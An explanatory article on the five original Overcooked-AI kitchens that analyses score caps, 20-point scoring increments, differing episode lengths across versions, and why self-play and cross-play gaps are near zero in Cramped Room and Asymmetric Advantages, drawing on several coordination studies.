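# Score ceilings and small margins on the five original Overcooked-AI kitchens

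## The game, the five kitchens and the methods compared on them

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to test whether an AI agent can work with a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many bowls of onion soup as they can before time runs out. The game became a standard test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes it as one of the most widely used.

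Many studies use the game to rank training methods. Researchers train agents by each method, pair them with partners they have never met, and compare how many soups the pairs deliver. If the totals for two methods are almost the same, the methods may be equally good, or the test may be unable to show a difference between them.

A school spelling test can have the same problem. Suppose a teacher reads out twenty easy words to an ordinary ten-year-old and to the winner of a national spelling competition, and both spell all twenty correctly. We can't conclude that they spell equally well, because the words were too easy. This is a ceiling effect, where a test can no longer separate competitors because most of them score near the top. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, as would happen if the teacher read out twenty obscure medical terms and both children got none right.

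Headroom is the distance between the scores being compared and the highest possible score, or cap. On a twenty-word test, a child who gets nineteen words right has a headroom of one, so no rival can win by more than one word. If two children both get eleven, either could have pulled ahead by up to nine words, so their tie is fair evidence that they are close in ability. Likewise, a small difference between two cooking agents is stronger evidence that they are close if the kitchen would have allowed many more soups.

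### How the game works

Each kitchen is a grid of tiles. The players walk on the floor tiles, and the other tiles are counters, pots, a serving area, and dispensers with unlimited onions or dishes. At every time step, each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the player and what the player is carrying. An empty-handed player facing an onion dispenser picks up an onion. A player carrying an onion and facing an empty counter puts the onion there, and the partner can then take it.

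To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, which cooks them for 20 steps. One player then fetches a dish, uses it to take the soup out of the pot and carries it to the serving area. The delivery earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. In the version of the game used in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), each player and each counter can hold only one item at a time, so every soup requires three separate onion deliveries to the pot and another trip for the dish.

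An episode (one complete game) lasts 400 steps in the tests by Carroll and colleagues. Only deliveries count towards the score. During training, Carroll and colleagues also gave their agents small rewards for intermediate actions, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually phased these out.

Both players in the 2019 game can see the whole kitchen, but none of the six actions lets them talk, so a player can learn the partner's plans only by watching the partner move. The players also share a reward, which Carroll and colleagues wanted as a contrast with competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the other side. In Overcooked, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and it hurts most when the agent was relying on the partner to play perfectly.

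Some later studies used different settings. Strouse and colleagues replaced onions with tomatoes without otherwise changing the recipe. They also ran episodes of 540 steps with software partners and 300 steps with people, and reported deliveries where others report points. Raw figures from two papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the agents.

### The five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues tested their agents on five fixed maps, most of them meant to pose a particular difficulty, either in moving around each other or in dividing the work. Because the two starting positions are not always equivalent, they also tested the agents with the positions swapped.

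Cramped Room is the simplest kitchen. It has six floor tiles surrounded by one pot, two onion dispensers, one dish dispenser and one serving tile, according to CoGrid's *Grid & Layouts*, a documentation page for a software package that re-creates some of the kitchens. Either player can do every step of the recipe. The designers meant the kitchen to test low-level movement, because two cooks easily collide in such a small space.

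In Asymmetric Advantages, the players are in separate rooms but can reach the same pots. The left player is close to a serving area but far from the ingredients, and the opposite is true for the right player. Carroll and colleagues wanted to see whether players would discover that they should split the work by position, with one filling the pots and the other serving.

Coordination Ring is a narrow loop of floor around a central counter. The players have to travel between the onions in the bottom left corner and the pots in the top right. They can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and Strouse and colleagues describe the two as equally successful. If the players go in opposite directions, they block each other, so the kitchen tests whether they can agree on a direction.

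Forced Coordination puts a counter between the players, so they cannot collide. The player on the left can reach the onions and dishes and has to pass them over the counter to the player on the right, who can reach the pots and the serving area. The designers meant the kitchen to test whether two players can form a joint plan when neither can serve a soup alone.

Counter Circuit is another loop, and a player can cook and deliver soups alone by walking all the way round it. Handing onions across the central counter to a partner near the pots is faster. Carroll and colleagues call this strategy non-obvious, and the kitchen is meant to test whether players find it. Players who walk the loop instead face the same choice of direction as in Coordination Ring.

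These are the designers' intentions. The scores may measure the intended skill in some kitchens but not in others.

### Copies, strangers and stand-ins

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agents compared here mostly learn their policies through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. J(A, B) is the average score when agents A and B play many episodes together. Most of the terms in this field refer to different choices of B.

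In self-play, B is a copy of A. Researchers use self-play to train agents and to test them, and the test score is J(A, A). An agent that always walks clockwise in Coordination Ring will do well in self-play, because its copy walks clockwise too and the two never meet head-on.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose a second run, with a different seed (random starting point), produces an agent that always walks anticlockwise. Both agents have excellent self-play scores, but they jam the corridor when paired. Each has learned a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of failure with the SP-XP gap, which is the self-play score minus the cross-play score.

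Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practising together first. An agent needs this ability when, for example, a person opens a website and starts cooking with it without a trial round. Gessler and colleagues also give a narrower, formal definition, in which the aim is to find a training algorithm whose agents learn independently of one another and still coordinate when they meet. This is why cross-play between runs of one method is a popular test. It needs no human participants, and agents that cannot cooperate with others from the same method are unlikely to do better with a human. Success in cross-play is weaker evidence about play with humans than failure is, because a method could push all its runs towards one convention. Its agents would then coordinate well with each other but still have trouble with a human who plays differently.

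A human proxy stands in for the person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen, and divided these games into two sets. On each set they trained a model by behaviour cloning, fitting it to predict the action that the person took in each situation. They used one model as a training partner and held the other back as the proxy for the test, so that no ordinary agent had practised with it.

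The best response to B is the policy A that maximizes J(A, B). If a partner in Cramped Room only ever carries onions to the pot, the best response is to fetch dishes and serve. For a population of partners, the best response is usually the policy with the highest average score across them. No agent can score more with a partner than the best response to that partner does, so Carroll and colleagues trained an agent directly with the human proxy and treated its score as a "gold standard". Reinforcement learning may miss the best policy, so this score may underestimate the true limit with that partner.

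### Building a population of partners

An agent that trains only with itself experiences only its own way of playing. One remedy is to train it with a model of human play, as Carroll and colleagues did, but that requires recordings of people. Partner-diversity methods are meant to provide the same benefit without recordings, by producing artificial partners that behave differently from one another.

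It usually works in two stages. The researchers first build a varied population of partners. They then freeze those partners, so that they stop learning, and train a new agent with partners drawn from the population until it approximates a best response to the whole group. Freezing is important because, as Strouse and colleagues explain, it makes the new agent adapt to partners that will not adapt to it. In Coordination Ring, the agent must walk clockwise with some partners and anticlockwise with others, and it has to work out which from the partner's movements during the episode.

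The methods differ mainly in how they create the variety, and behind that in what they count as a difference between two partners.

Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, trains 32 self-play agents from different seeds and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained snapshot of each. Training from different seeds produces agents with different conventions, and keeping the earlier snapshots adds a range of skill levels.

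TrajeDi (Trajectory Diversity) rewards the population for producing different trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that make up an episode. It measures the difference with a generalisation of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard statistical distance between probability distributions. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated the method on the card game Hanabi.

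*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents Maximum Entropy Population, a method that averages the policies of all the agents and gives a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of that average. The bonus is high when individual agents vary their actions, and also when each agent is predictable but acts differently from the others, as when one always turns left and another always turns right.

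Hidden-Utility Self-Play gives some partners a private goal. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) draw random rewards for game events such as handling an object or delivering a soup, train a separate partner on each set of rewards, and keep the partners whose behaviour differs most.

COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning), described in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), builds its population during training, one strategy at a time. It trains each new strategy as an approximate best response to the existing ones, with extra weight on those that are hard to cooperate with.

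CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method, also adds conventions one at a time. It rewards each new convention for scoring well with itself and badly with the earlier convention it is most compatible with. It also starts some training from situations reached by mixing self-play and cross-play, and rewards only cooperation from there, to stop agents from sabotaging the game whenever they recognise an outsider.

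The methods also differ in the second stage. Zhao and colleagues worry that an agent trained for the best average score will exploit the easy partners and neglect the difficult ones, so they pair it with the difficult ones more often. Sarkar and colleagues make a larger change by training their final agent in self-play while it also learns to imitate the conventions in the population.

The later methods partly respond to criticisms of the earlier ones. Sarkar and colleagues object to statistical measures of difference because two agents may count as diverse for taking different routes to the same pot, although a partner could work with either in the same way. Li and colleagues object to fixed goals for a whole population because the average can rise while the agent still fails with particular members. Yu and colleagues object that self-play partners all pursue the game's reward, while people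 may not. When they ran Fictitious Co-Play in a kitchen with orders for both onion and tomato soup, every partner in the population learned to cook only onions, because onion soup takes fewer steps. The final agent then ignored a human who was collecting tomatoes and spoiled the soup by mixing onions and tomatoes.

That last failure could not have occurred in the original five kitchens, where onion soup is the only dish and a preference for tomatoes would have no effect. Yu and colleagues tested on three of those kitchens (Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit) and added two with tomato orders, where an agent has to watch which ingredient its partner picks up.

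## How one pot and a 400-step clock cap the score

The highest possible score in a kitchen depends on how quickly two perfect players could make soup there. This limit is easiest to work out for Cramped Room, which has only one pot. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes good play in this kitchen as keeping the pot in continuous use without the players blocking each other. The cap therefore depends mainly on the cycle length, the number of steps between taking one soup out of the pot and taking out the next.

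The calculation below is based on the map and the rules and is not a published result. It gives a shortest cycle of 28 steps and a cap of 14 soups, or 280 points, in a 400-step episode.

### The map and the rules

This is the kitchen as CoGrid draws it, with numbers added for the six floor squares:

```
counter   counter   POT       counter   counter
ONIONS    1         2         3         ONIONS
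counter   4         5         6         counter
counter   DISHES    counter   SERVING   counter
```

CoGrid's map is a re-creation, but it matches descriptions of the original. The documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning toolkit, says the original kitchen is five tiles by four, the same size as CoGrid's. Carroll and colleagues mention two ways to carry a soup from the pot to the serving area, "right-down-interact" and "down-right-down-interact", and both work on CoGrid's map.

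One of those two routes to square 6 takes an extra step, because moving in a direction also turns the player to face that way. Going right and then down leaves the player facing the serving area. Going down and then right leaves the player facing the counter, so the player has to press "down" again to turn.

According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Instructions*, the guide for people who play the online demo, the players cannot occupy the same square, and the soup starts cooking by itself once the third onion is in the pot.

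Only square 2 touches the pot, so a player must stand there to add each onion and to collect the soup. A player carries one item at a time and can reach only the pot from that square, so they have to leave it before adding another onion.

### The shortest cycle

The count starts when player A takes a finished soup out of the pot. While that soup was cooking, A and the other player, B, prepared for the next one. B is now waiting on square 5 with an onion, and two more onions are on counters, one below square 5 and one to the right of square 6.

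| Step | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the soup, standing on square 2 | Waits on square 5 with an onion |
| 1 | Moves right to 3 | Moves up to 2, facing the pot |
| 2 | Moves down to 6, facing the serving area | Puts in the first onion |
| 3 | Serves the soup | Moves down to 5, facing the counter |
| 4 | Turns right towards the counter | Picks up the onion lying there |
| 5 | Picks up the onion lying there | Moves up to 2, facing the pot |
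| 6 | Moves left to 5 | Puts in the second onion |
| 7 | Moves up to 2, facing the pot | Moves left to 1, facing the onions |
| 8 | Puts in the third onion | Picks up a new onion |

The pot then cooks for 20 steps, so the next soup is ready at step 28. Meanwhile, the players have to put two new onions on the counters, fetch a dish and return to their places. They can do this in 11 steps, so they can repeat the cycle for the whole episode.

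They cannot shorten the cycle. A is standing at the pot at step 0, so B needs one step to get there and another to put in the first onion. B then needs at least four steps to step away, pick up a second onion, step back and put it in, which brings them to step 6. A needs two more steps to take B's place and add the third, so it goes in at step 8 at the earliest. If A supplied the second onion instead, A would first have to get rid of the soup and could not put in an onion before step 7. The third onion would then go in at step 9 or later.

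From any two starting squares, the players can fill the pot within 11 steps. They can take out the first soup at step 31 and the fourteenth at step 395, thirteen cycles later. Serving it takes three steps, so they finish at step 398, which leaves too little time for a fifteenth.

This result depends on two timing assumptions. The first is that B can step onto a square in the same step that A leaves it. If B has to wait until A has gone, the two changes of place at the pot each take an extra step, and the cycle takes 30 steps. The second is that the step in which the third onion goes in is the first of the 20 cooking steps. If the timer starts one step later, the cycle takes 29 steps. In either case, the players have time for only 13 soups, and the cap falls to 260.

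If both details worked against the players, the cap would be 240. Gessler and colleagues' trained agents average 259 in self-play, so assuming their episodes lasted the usual 400 steps, at least one of the two details must favor the players in the version they used.

An average score of 259 is almost exactly 13 soups per episode. On the generous reading of both rules, 13 soups is also the limit for a pair that never uses the counters, because their shortest cycle is 30 steps if they carry every onion straight from a dispenser to the pot. The agents may therefore have learned to play almost perfectly without discovering that they could save time by leaving onions on the counters. We would have to watch them play to be sure.

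Under either reading, a new method could beat these agents by at most 21 points, or about one soup per episode. If the cap is 260, it could beat them by only one point.

### Twenty points at a time

In a single episode, the score can only change in increments of 20 points, because a soup earns nothing until a player serves it. As a result, many differences in skill don't affect the score. In a 400-step episode, a pair with a steady cycle of 31 steps per soup delivers 12 soups and scores 240 points, and so does a pair with a cycle of 33. A pair with a cycle of 34 delivers only 11 soups and scores 220.

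Averages over many episodes can fall between these steps, which makes them look more precise than they are. Gessler and colleagues' agents average 259 when paired with copies of themselves and 257 when paired with agents from other training runs. That two-point difference equals one soup in ten episodes. Two cooks getting in each other's way at the wrong moment in one of those episodes could cause it.

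Small margins are easier to interpret when converted into soups. A five-point advantage means one extra soup in every four episodes. That difference may be real and repeatable, but it does not mean that one agent is visibly better in a typical game.

### What one cook can do alone

Carroll and colleagues provide a rough lower reference point for interpreting a cap. Before training their models of human play, they discarded recordings in which a pair scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. The recordings lasted about 1,200 steps, three times as long as a test episode, so dividing the score thresholds by three gives approximate values for 400 steps.

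| Kitchen | Threshold for about 1,200 steps | Rescaled to 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 73 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 93 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 50 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 53 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 60 |

These are cut-offs for discarding bad data, not measurements of people playing alone. The Coordination Ring cut-off of 150 isn't a possible score when every soup is worth 20 points. Dividing by three also gives a figure slightly too high for a short episode, because players start each one with an empty pot.

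In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup without the other, so a person playing alone would score zero. Carroll and colleagues' explanation therefore cannot be right for this kitchen, and the threshold of 160 must reflect some other judgement about what counts as poor play.

Based on the thresholds, one person alone in Cramped Room scores about 73 points and a perfect pair scores 260 or 280. The trained agents are close to the top of this range, but much of the gap between the solo and pair scores comes from speed rather than teamwork. By the same counting as before, a single player who never wastes a step can complete a cycle in 39 steps and deliver ten soups in an episode, for 200 points, while the partner only has to stand out of the way on square 1.

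A perfect second cook therefore adds at most 80 points to what a perfect first cook can earn alone. This is awkward for a test of cooperation, because an agent could get most of the available points in this kitchen by being fast and avoiding collisions, without understanding much about what its partner is trying to do.

### The near-optimal planner

Carroll and colleagues also wrote a planner to estimate how well two players could do. A planner works out a sequence of actions in advance instead of learning a policy through trial and error. Theirs controls one player but plans for both.

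The planner works at two levels. The lower level calculates in advance the best routes for both players from any pair of starting positions to any pair of destinations, allowing for the players blocking each other. The higher level combines larger actions, such as "get an onion" or "serve the dish", and uses the stored routes to look up how many steps each combination would take. It then searches for the sequence with the fewest steps using A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising partial plans first.

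The partner may not follow the plan, so the agent carries out only the first action, then observes what the partner did and replans. When two copies of this planner play together, each one's assumptions about the other are correct. Carroll and colleagues found that such pairs scored higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the learned agents of 2019 had room to improve, at least in the kitchens where the comparison was possible.

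Carroll and colleagues report planning results for only two kitchens because a related planner, which used a model of the human partner, needed too much computing for the others. They say counters matter little in those two kitchens, so neither can be Forced Coordination, where every onion has to cross a counter.

They call the planner near-optimal because it takes several shortcuts:

- It keeps track of where the players are but not which way they are facing. This reduces the number of routes by a factor of 16, since each of the two players can face four ways, but a player sometimes has to spend an extra step on turning.
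- It does not consider leaving items on counters. In Cramped Room, this rules out the 28-step cycle, and the best that remains takes 30 steps.
- It looks only three deliveries ahead. Carroll and colleagues expected that looking four deliveries ahead would make little difference.

The planning tests lasted only 100 steps, which is a more serious problem for using their results as caps. Carroll and colleagues multiplied the scores by four to compare them with the other agents' 400-step results. But the players start with an empty pot, so multiplying by four counts the slow beginning four times.

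In Cramped Room, a perfect pair would take soups out of the pot at steps 31, 59 and 87, and would deliver three soups in 100 steps. Multiplying their 60 points by four gives 240, but the same pair would earn 280 in a real 400-step episode. One soup more or less in the short test also changes the final figure by 80 points. The planner's scores are therefore useful for comparing planners, but the true cap could be considerably higher.

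### Different versions have different caps

A score of 240 may be poor in one version of the game and perfect in another. Even the original developers' code has changed. *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, HumanCompatibleAI's code for reproducing the 2019 experiments, requires a specific older version of the game and comes with a warning not to expect it to work with the current one.

In *Overcooked*, the blogger yuelin301 describes later code in which a player has to start the cooking by hand. In Cramped Room, this adds only one step per soup, because the player who puts in the third onion is already facing the pot with empty hands. But that step lengthens the shortest cycle from 28 steps to 29, which leaves no time for a fourteenth soup and lowers the cap from 280 to 260.

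Episode lengths also vary. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses 200 steps, while Strouse and colleagues use 300 and 540. The next table gives the resulting score limits for Cramped Room, assuming the other rules stay the same, cooking starts automatically and the first soup comes out of the pot at step 31.

| Episode length | Without using counters (30-step cycle) | Using counters (28-step cycle) |
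|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 6 soups, 120 points | 6 soups, 120 points |
| 300 steps | 9 soups, 180 points | 10 soups, 200 points |
| 400 steps | 13 soups, 260 points | 14 soups, 280 points |
| 540 steps | 17 soups, 340 points | 19 soups, 380 points |

The value of the counters depends on the length of the episode. A pair that discovers the faster cycle gains nothing in a 200-step episode, because time runs out before it can finish another soup, but it gains two soups in a 540-step episode. A longer episode can therefore separate two pairs that would tie in a short one.

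The table also shows why we can't compare scores across studies by simply rescaling them. Doubling the maximum score for 200 steps gives 240, well below the actual maximum for 400 steps. Multiplying a study's deliveries by 20 converts them into points but does not correct for episode length.

Some versions also change the rewards. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) keeps the usual 20 points per soup in its version of the five kitchens, which comes from JaxMARL, a package of fast environments for training several agents together. CoGrid's *Overcooked* describes a version that also gives 20 points per delivery but adds three points for each onion put in a pot and five for putting a finished soup in a dish, so a complete three-onion soup earns 34 points. Episodes in that version last 1,000 steps by default and the soup takes 30 steps to cook, so its totals are of very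 little use for judging scores in the 2019 game.

Under other scoring rules, two pairs that deliver the same number of soups can get different scores. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) describes the goal as delivering orders, with a bonus for early ones and a penalty for late ones. The later code that yuelin301 describes also allows bonus recipes, which usually double the value of a soup.

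In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) report a score of 800.9 for self-play agents in a two-player version of Asymmetric Advantages. The original kitchen has two pots. Each pot starts empty and takes 20 steps to cook a soup, so together they cannot produce as many as 40 soups in 400 steps. At 20 points per soup, no pair of agents could reach 800. Sheng and Paleja must have used different rewards, a different map or longer episodes for that test, so their score is not comparable with the 278 that Gessler and colleagues report for the kitchen of the same name.

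## Why separately trained agents already score near the maximum in two kitchens

Gessler and colleagues found that in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents score almost as well with agents they did not train with as with copies of themselves.

The researchers trained ten agents by plain self-play, each from its own seed, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each agent trained for 10 million steps without playing with the other nine. The researchers then tested every pairing, including each agent with a copy of itself, over 500 episodes.

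| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | SP-XP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 ± 1 | 278 ± 1 | 0 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and they are small enough to rule out a failed pairing hidden by the average. Ten agents make 90 pairings of different agents if we count the two starting positions separately. If one pairing had scored zero in Cramped Room while the rest scored 260, the standard deviation would have been about 27.

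A diversity method is supposed to recover the points that an agent loses when it plays with a stranger instead of a copy of itself. In this test, the agent loses two points in one kitchen and none in the other. A tie between two diversity methods here therefore doesn't show which one prepares an agent better for strangers, and if one method wins by ten points, most of its advantage must come from faster cooking.

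### How close the two scores are to the cap

In Cramped Room, the agents also come within about one soup of the cap. The cap depends on two timing details, and Gessler and colleagues describe their software closely enough to settle both. In each step, the program moves the players, then carries out their interactions, and then advances the pot timers. A player can therefore step onto a square while the partner is leaving it, as long as the two don't trade places. The step in which the third onion goes in should also count as the first step of cooking. Both details favor the players, so the cap is 280 for a 400-step episode.

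In Asymmetric Advantages, by contrast, a score of 278 is just under 14 soups, or one every 28 or 29 steps. Either of the kitchen's two pots could keep up that pace alone.

The plain self-play agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* score far more there, with 500 points when paired with copies of themselves and 499 when paired with each other. Longer episodes probably don't explain the difference, because the same method averages 253 in Cramped Room, close to the 259 in the table above. A single pot cannot cook 25 soups in 400 steps when each soup takes 20 steps, so these agents must have used both pots.

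Gessler and colleagues' ten agents probably used only one of the two pots in this kitchen. The agents they trained later, with a different neural network, used both, which the researchers say earlier policies had struggled to do.

So 278 is near the maximum for one pot but well below the maximum for the kitchen. A new method could gain more than 200 points by learning to use the second pot. That would show better cooking, but not that the agent had become better at working with strangers. The SP-XP gap is close to zero whether the agents score 278 or 500. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* leaves this kitchen out of its main comparison because cross-play scores there are generally high regardless of the method.

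The small gap in Cramped Room is less certain. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, ten self-play agents average 253 with copies of themselves but 187 with each other, a gap of 66 points. Both research teams used PPO and ten seeds in the same kitchen, so the difference between their results probably comes from the details of training.

One possible cause is the amount of training. The agents with the large gap trained for 30 million steps instead of 10 million, and may have become more dependent on their own habits. Another possible cause is that Gessler and colleagues gave their ten agents a fairly large bonus for unpredictable actions, which may have led them through a wider range of situations. The bonus was four times the one used later to train agents on partially observable versions of the same kitchens. These are guesses, and testing them would require an experiment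 that varied one setting at a time.

With partners like these, a diversity method has room to improve scores even in the simplest kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play's agents average 227 in cross-play in the same test, 40 points more than plain self-play agents. They also score only 224 with copies of themselves, so a small gap between the two scores doesn't always mean that both are high.

### Few strategies, or strategies that don't clash

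Gessler and colleagues attribute the near-zero gaps to the two kitchens having "few high payoff strategies". If there are only a few good ways to cook, separate training runs will tend to find the same ones. A partner from another run then does roughly what the agent's own copy would have done, so the agent never ends up in an unfamiliar situation.

Another possible explanation, especially for Asymmetric Advantages, is that agents may work well together even if they behave quite differently. The players in this kitchen work in separate rooms and can't block each other, so a partner that takes a strange route to the onions still gets them into the pot. A gap of zero shows that the agents' strategies are compatible, but many different strategies could be compatible here.

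To choose between these explanations, we need to know how much variety each kitchen allows. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence from their tests of the entropy bonus in Maximum Entropy Population. In each situation, they average the agents' probabilities for each of the six actions and calculate the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the average probability of an action, and the sum runs over all six actions. H is zero if the whole population always chooses the same action, and reaches its maximum of ln 6, about 1.792, if all six actions are equally likely. Raising e to the power of H makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the number of equally likely actions that would be just as unpredictable.

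Zhao and colleagues trained populations with eight different weights on the bonus and recorded the entropy when the reward was highest during training. The table shows three of those weights. The last two columns are converted from the paper's figures.

| Kitchen | Entropy, weight 0 | Entropy, weight 0.01 | Entropy, weight 0.05 | Equivalent actions, weight 0 | Equivalent actions, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
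| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.127 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.364 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.996 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.079 | 1.703 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

Without the bonus, entropy is almost the same in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit. With the largest bonus, it rises only slightly in Cramped Room but reaches its maximum in Counter Circuit. This suggests, but does not prove, that there are few ways to cook in Cramped Room and many in Counter Circuit.

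But the figure for Counter Circuit is too high to come from five agents that each have a clear strategy. If every agent were completely predictable, the five could choose at most five different actions in any situation, and the entropy could not exceed ln 5, or about 1.609. The actual entropy is 1.791, so individual agents must be acting partly at random. Since their average action probabilities are almost equal across all six actions, the most likely explanation is that they had barely learned to cook.

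At a weight of 0.05, completely random play earns an entropy bonus of about 36 points over 400 steps, less than the value of two soups. In Cramped Room, agents soon learn to earn much more than that by cooking. In Counter Circuit, where the walk from the onions to the pots is longer, agents that have not yet delivered a soup may do better by staying random. The rise in entropy may therefore reflect how hard it is to learn to cook in a kitchen at all. Zhao and colleagues used a weight of only 0.01 for their final agents in both kitchens. At that weight, entropy rises by 0.086 in Cramped Room and 0.163 in Counter Circuit, a much smaller difference than at 0.05.

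Coordination Ring is another reason for caution, because its entropy rises even less than Cramped Room's, yet Gessler and colleagues' agents lose the most points there when paired with partners they didn't train with. The kitchen has only two conventions, moving clockwise or anticlockwise, but they clash when partners choose different ones. Population entropy can show that a bonus made the agents less predictable as a group, but not how many good strategies a kitchen has or whether those strategies clash.

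### Separating difference from randomness

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure for this purpose, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the population. This is the entropy of the average policy, as before, minus the average entropy of the individual agents' policies.

Suppose one agent always turns left and another always turns right. Their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Each agent is perfectly predictable and has an entropy of zero, so the divergence is 0.693. If both agents instead flip a coin at every step, the average policy is the same, but each agent also has an entropy of 0.693, so the divergence is zero. Population entropy is 0.693 for both pairs, although only the first pair contains two different strategies.

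Zhang and colleagues studied populations of eight agents in all five kitchens. They collected the situations that came up when the agents played with copies of themselves, then compared what all eight would do in each situation.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.261 | 0.336 | 0.467 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.242 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
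| Coordination Ring | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.281 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |

Fictitious Co-Play builds its population from ordinary self-play agents, so the values in its column are for agents that were not rewarded for being different. The two lowest values are in Asymmetric Advantages and Cramped Room. Ranking all five kitchens by this column gives the same order as ranking them by the SP-XP gaps that Gessler and colleagues measured. Five kitchens is a small sample, and the two teams trained different agents, but these results are good evidence that separate self-play runs end up with similar behavior in these two kitchens.

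The other columns weaken the case that the kitchens alone are responsible. CoMeDi, which rewards new conventions for being incompatible with the old ones, produces more variety in Cramped Room than ordinary self-play produces in any of the five kitchens. So agents can behave differently there if their training rewards it. It is less clear whether they can do so and still score well, because the divergence doesn't account for how many soups each agent delivers. The explanation that best fits these results is that self-play leads to a narrow range of behavior in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, although a wider range is possible.

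### Practising from other agents' situations

An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner because their conventions conflict, or because the partner leads it into a situation that it never met in training but could easily have learned to handle. Gessler and colleagues call the second problem poor state coverage.

They illustrate it with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees only the bulbs and has to name the animal. He can always get it right by checking whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs separately and then swapped the partners, the agents often failed, because each Bob had learned only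 the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob who had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

To find out how much of the gap in Overcooked has this cause, the researchers trained another ten agents with a procedure they call state augmentation:

1. Every agent plays some episodes with every other agent. The researchers save every tenth state from these games, including where the players are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
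2. Each agent then trains by self-play as usual, except that every episode begins from a randomly chosen saved state instead of the normal starting position.
3. The researchers empty the collection, let the improved agents play each other again, and save new states. They do this for ten rounds, with the same total amount of training as before.

Different agents never learn together, so they can't agree on a convention during training. Each agent only has to continue playing with a copy of itself from a situation that two other agents may have created.

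The agents are not fully independent, though, because all ten use the same collection of states. Each one practises in situations created by the partners it will meet in the test. This setup is reasonable for diagnosing the cause of a gap, but the result may not hold for a partner whose games were never in the collection.

The procedure reduced the gap by 47 to 60 points in the other three kitchens but didn't help in Cramped Room or Asymmetric Advantages. The cross-play score fell from 257 to 255 in Cramped Room and from 278 to 276 in Asymmetric Advantages, and the gaps grew to 4 points and 1 point. Changes this small could be due to chance, or spending less time on normal openings could have slightly hurt performance.

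We should expect this null result if the agents never led each other into unfamiliar situations in these kitchens. But it is weak evidence for that explanation, because the gap was already almost zero and no treatment could have reduced it much. A more informative test would repeat the procedure with agents like those in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, which lose 66 points with strangers in Cramped Room. If state augmentation eliminated that loss, poor state coverage would be its likely cause.

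The saved states also come only from games between AI agents, so the agents get no practice with situations that no pair of them ever creates.

### When a person leaves plates on the counters

People create such situations easily. Gessler and colleagues tried the online demo by Carroll and colleagues, where a visitor can play with several kinds of trained agent, including some trained with a model of human play. They found that agents got stuck even in Cramped Room if the person left plates on several counters. Some agents stood still in a corner, and others repeatedly put an onion on a counter and picked it up again.

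The kitchen still had everything the players needed to make soup, and the agents could already do each step. But a soup needs only one plate, so two copies of a well-trained agent gain little by leaving plates all over the room. An agent that has only played with a copy of itself may never have seen a kitchen in that state.

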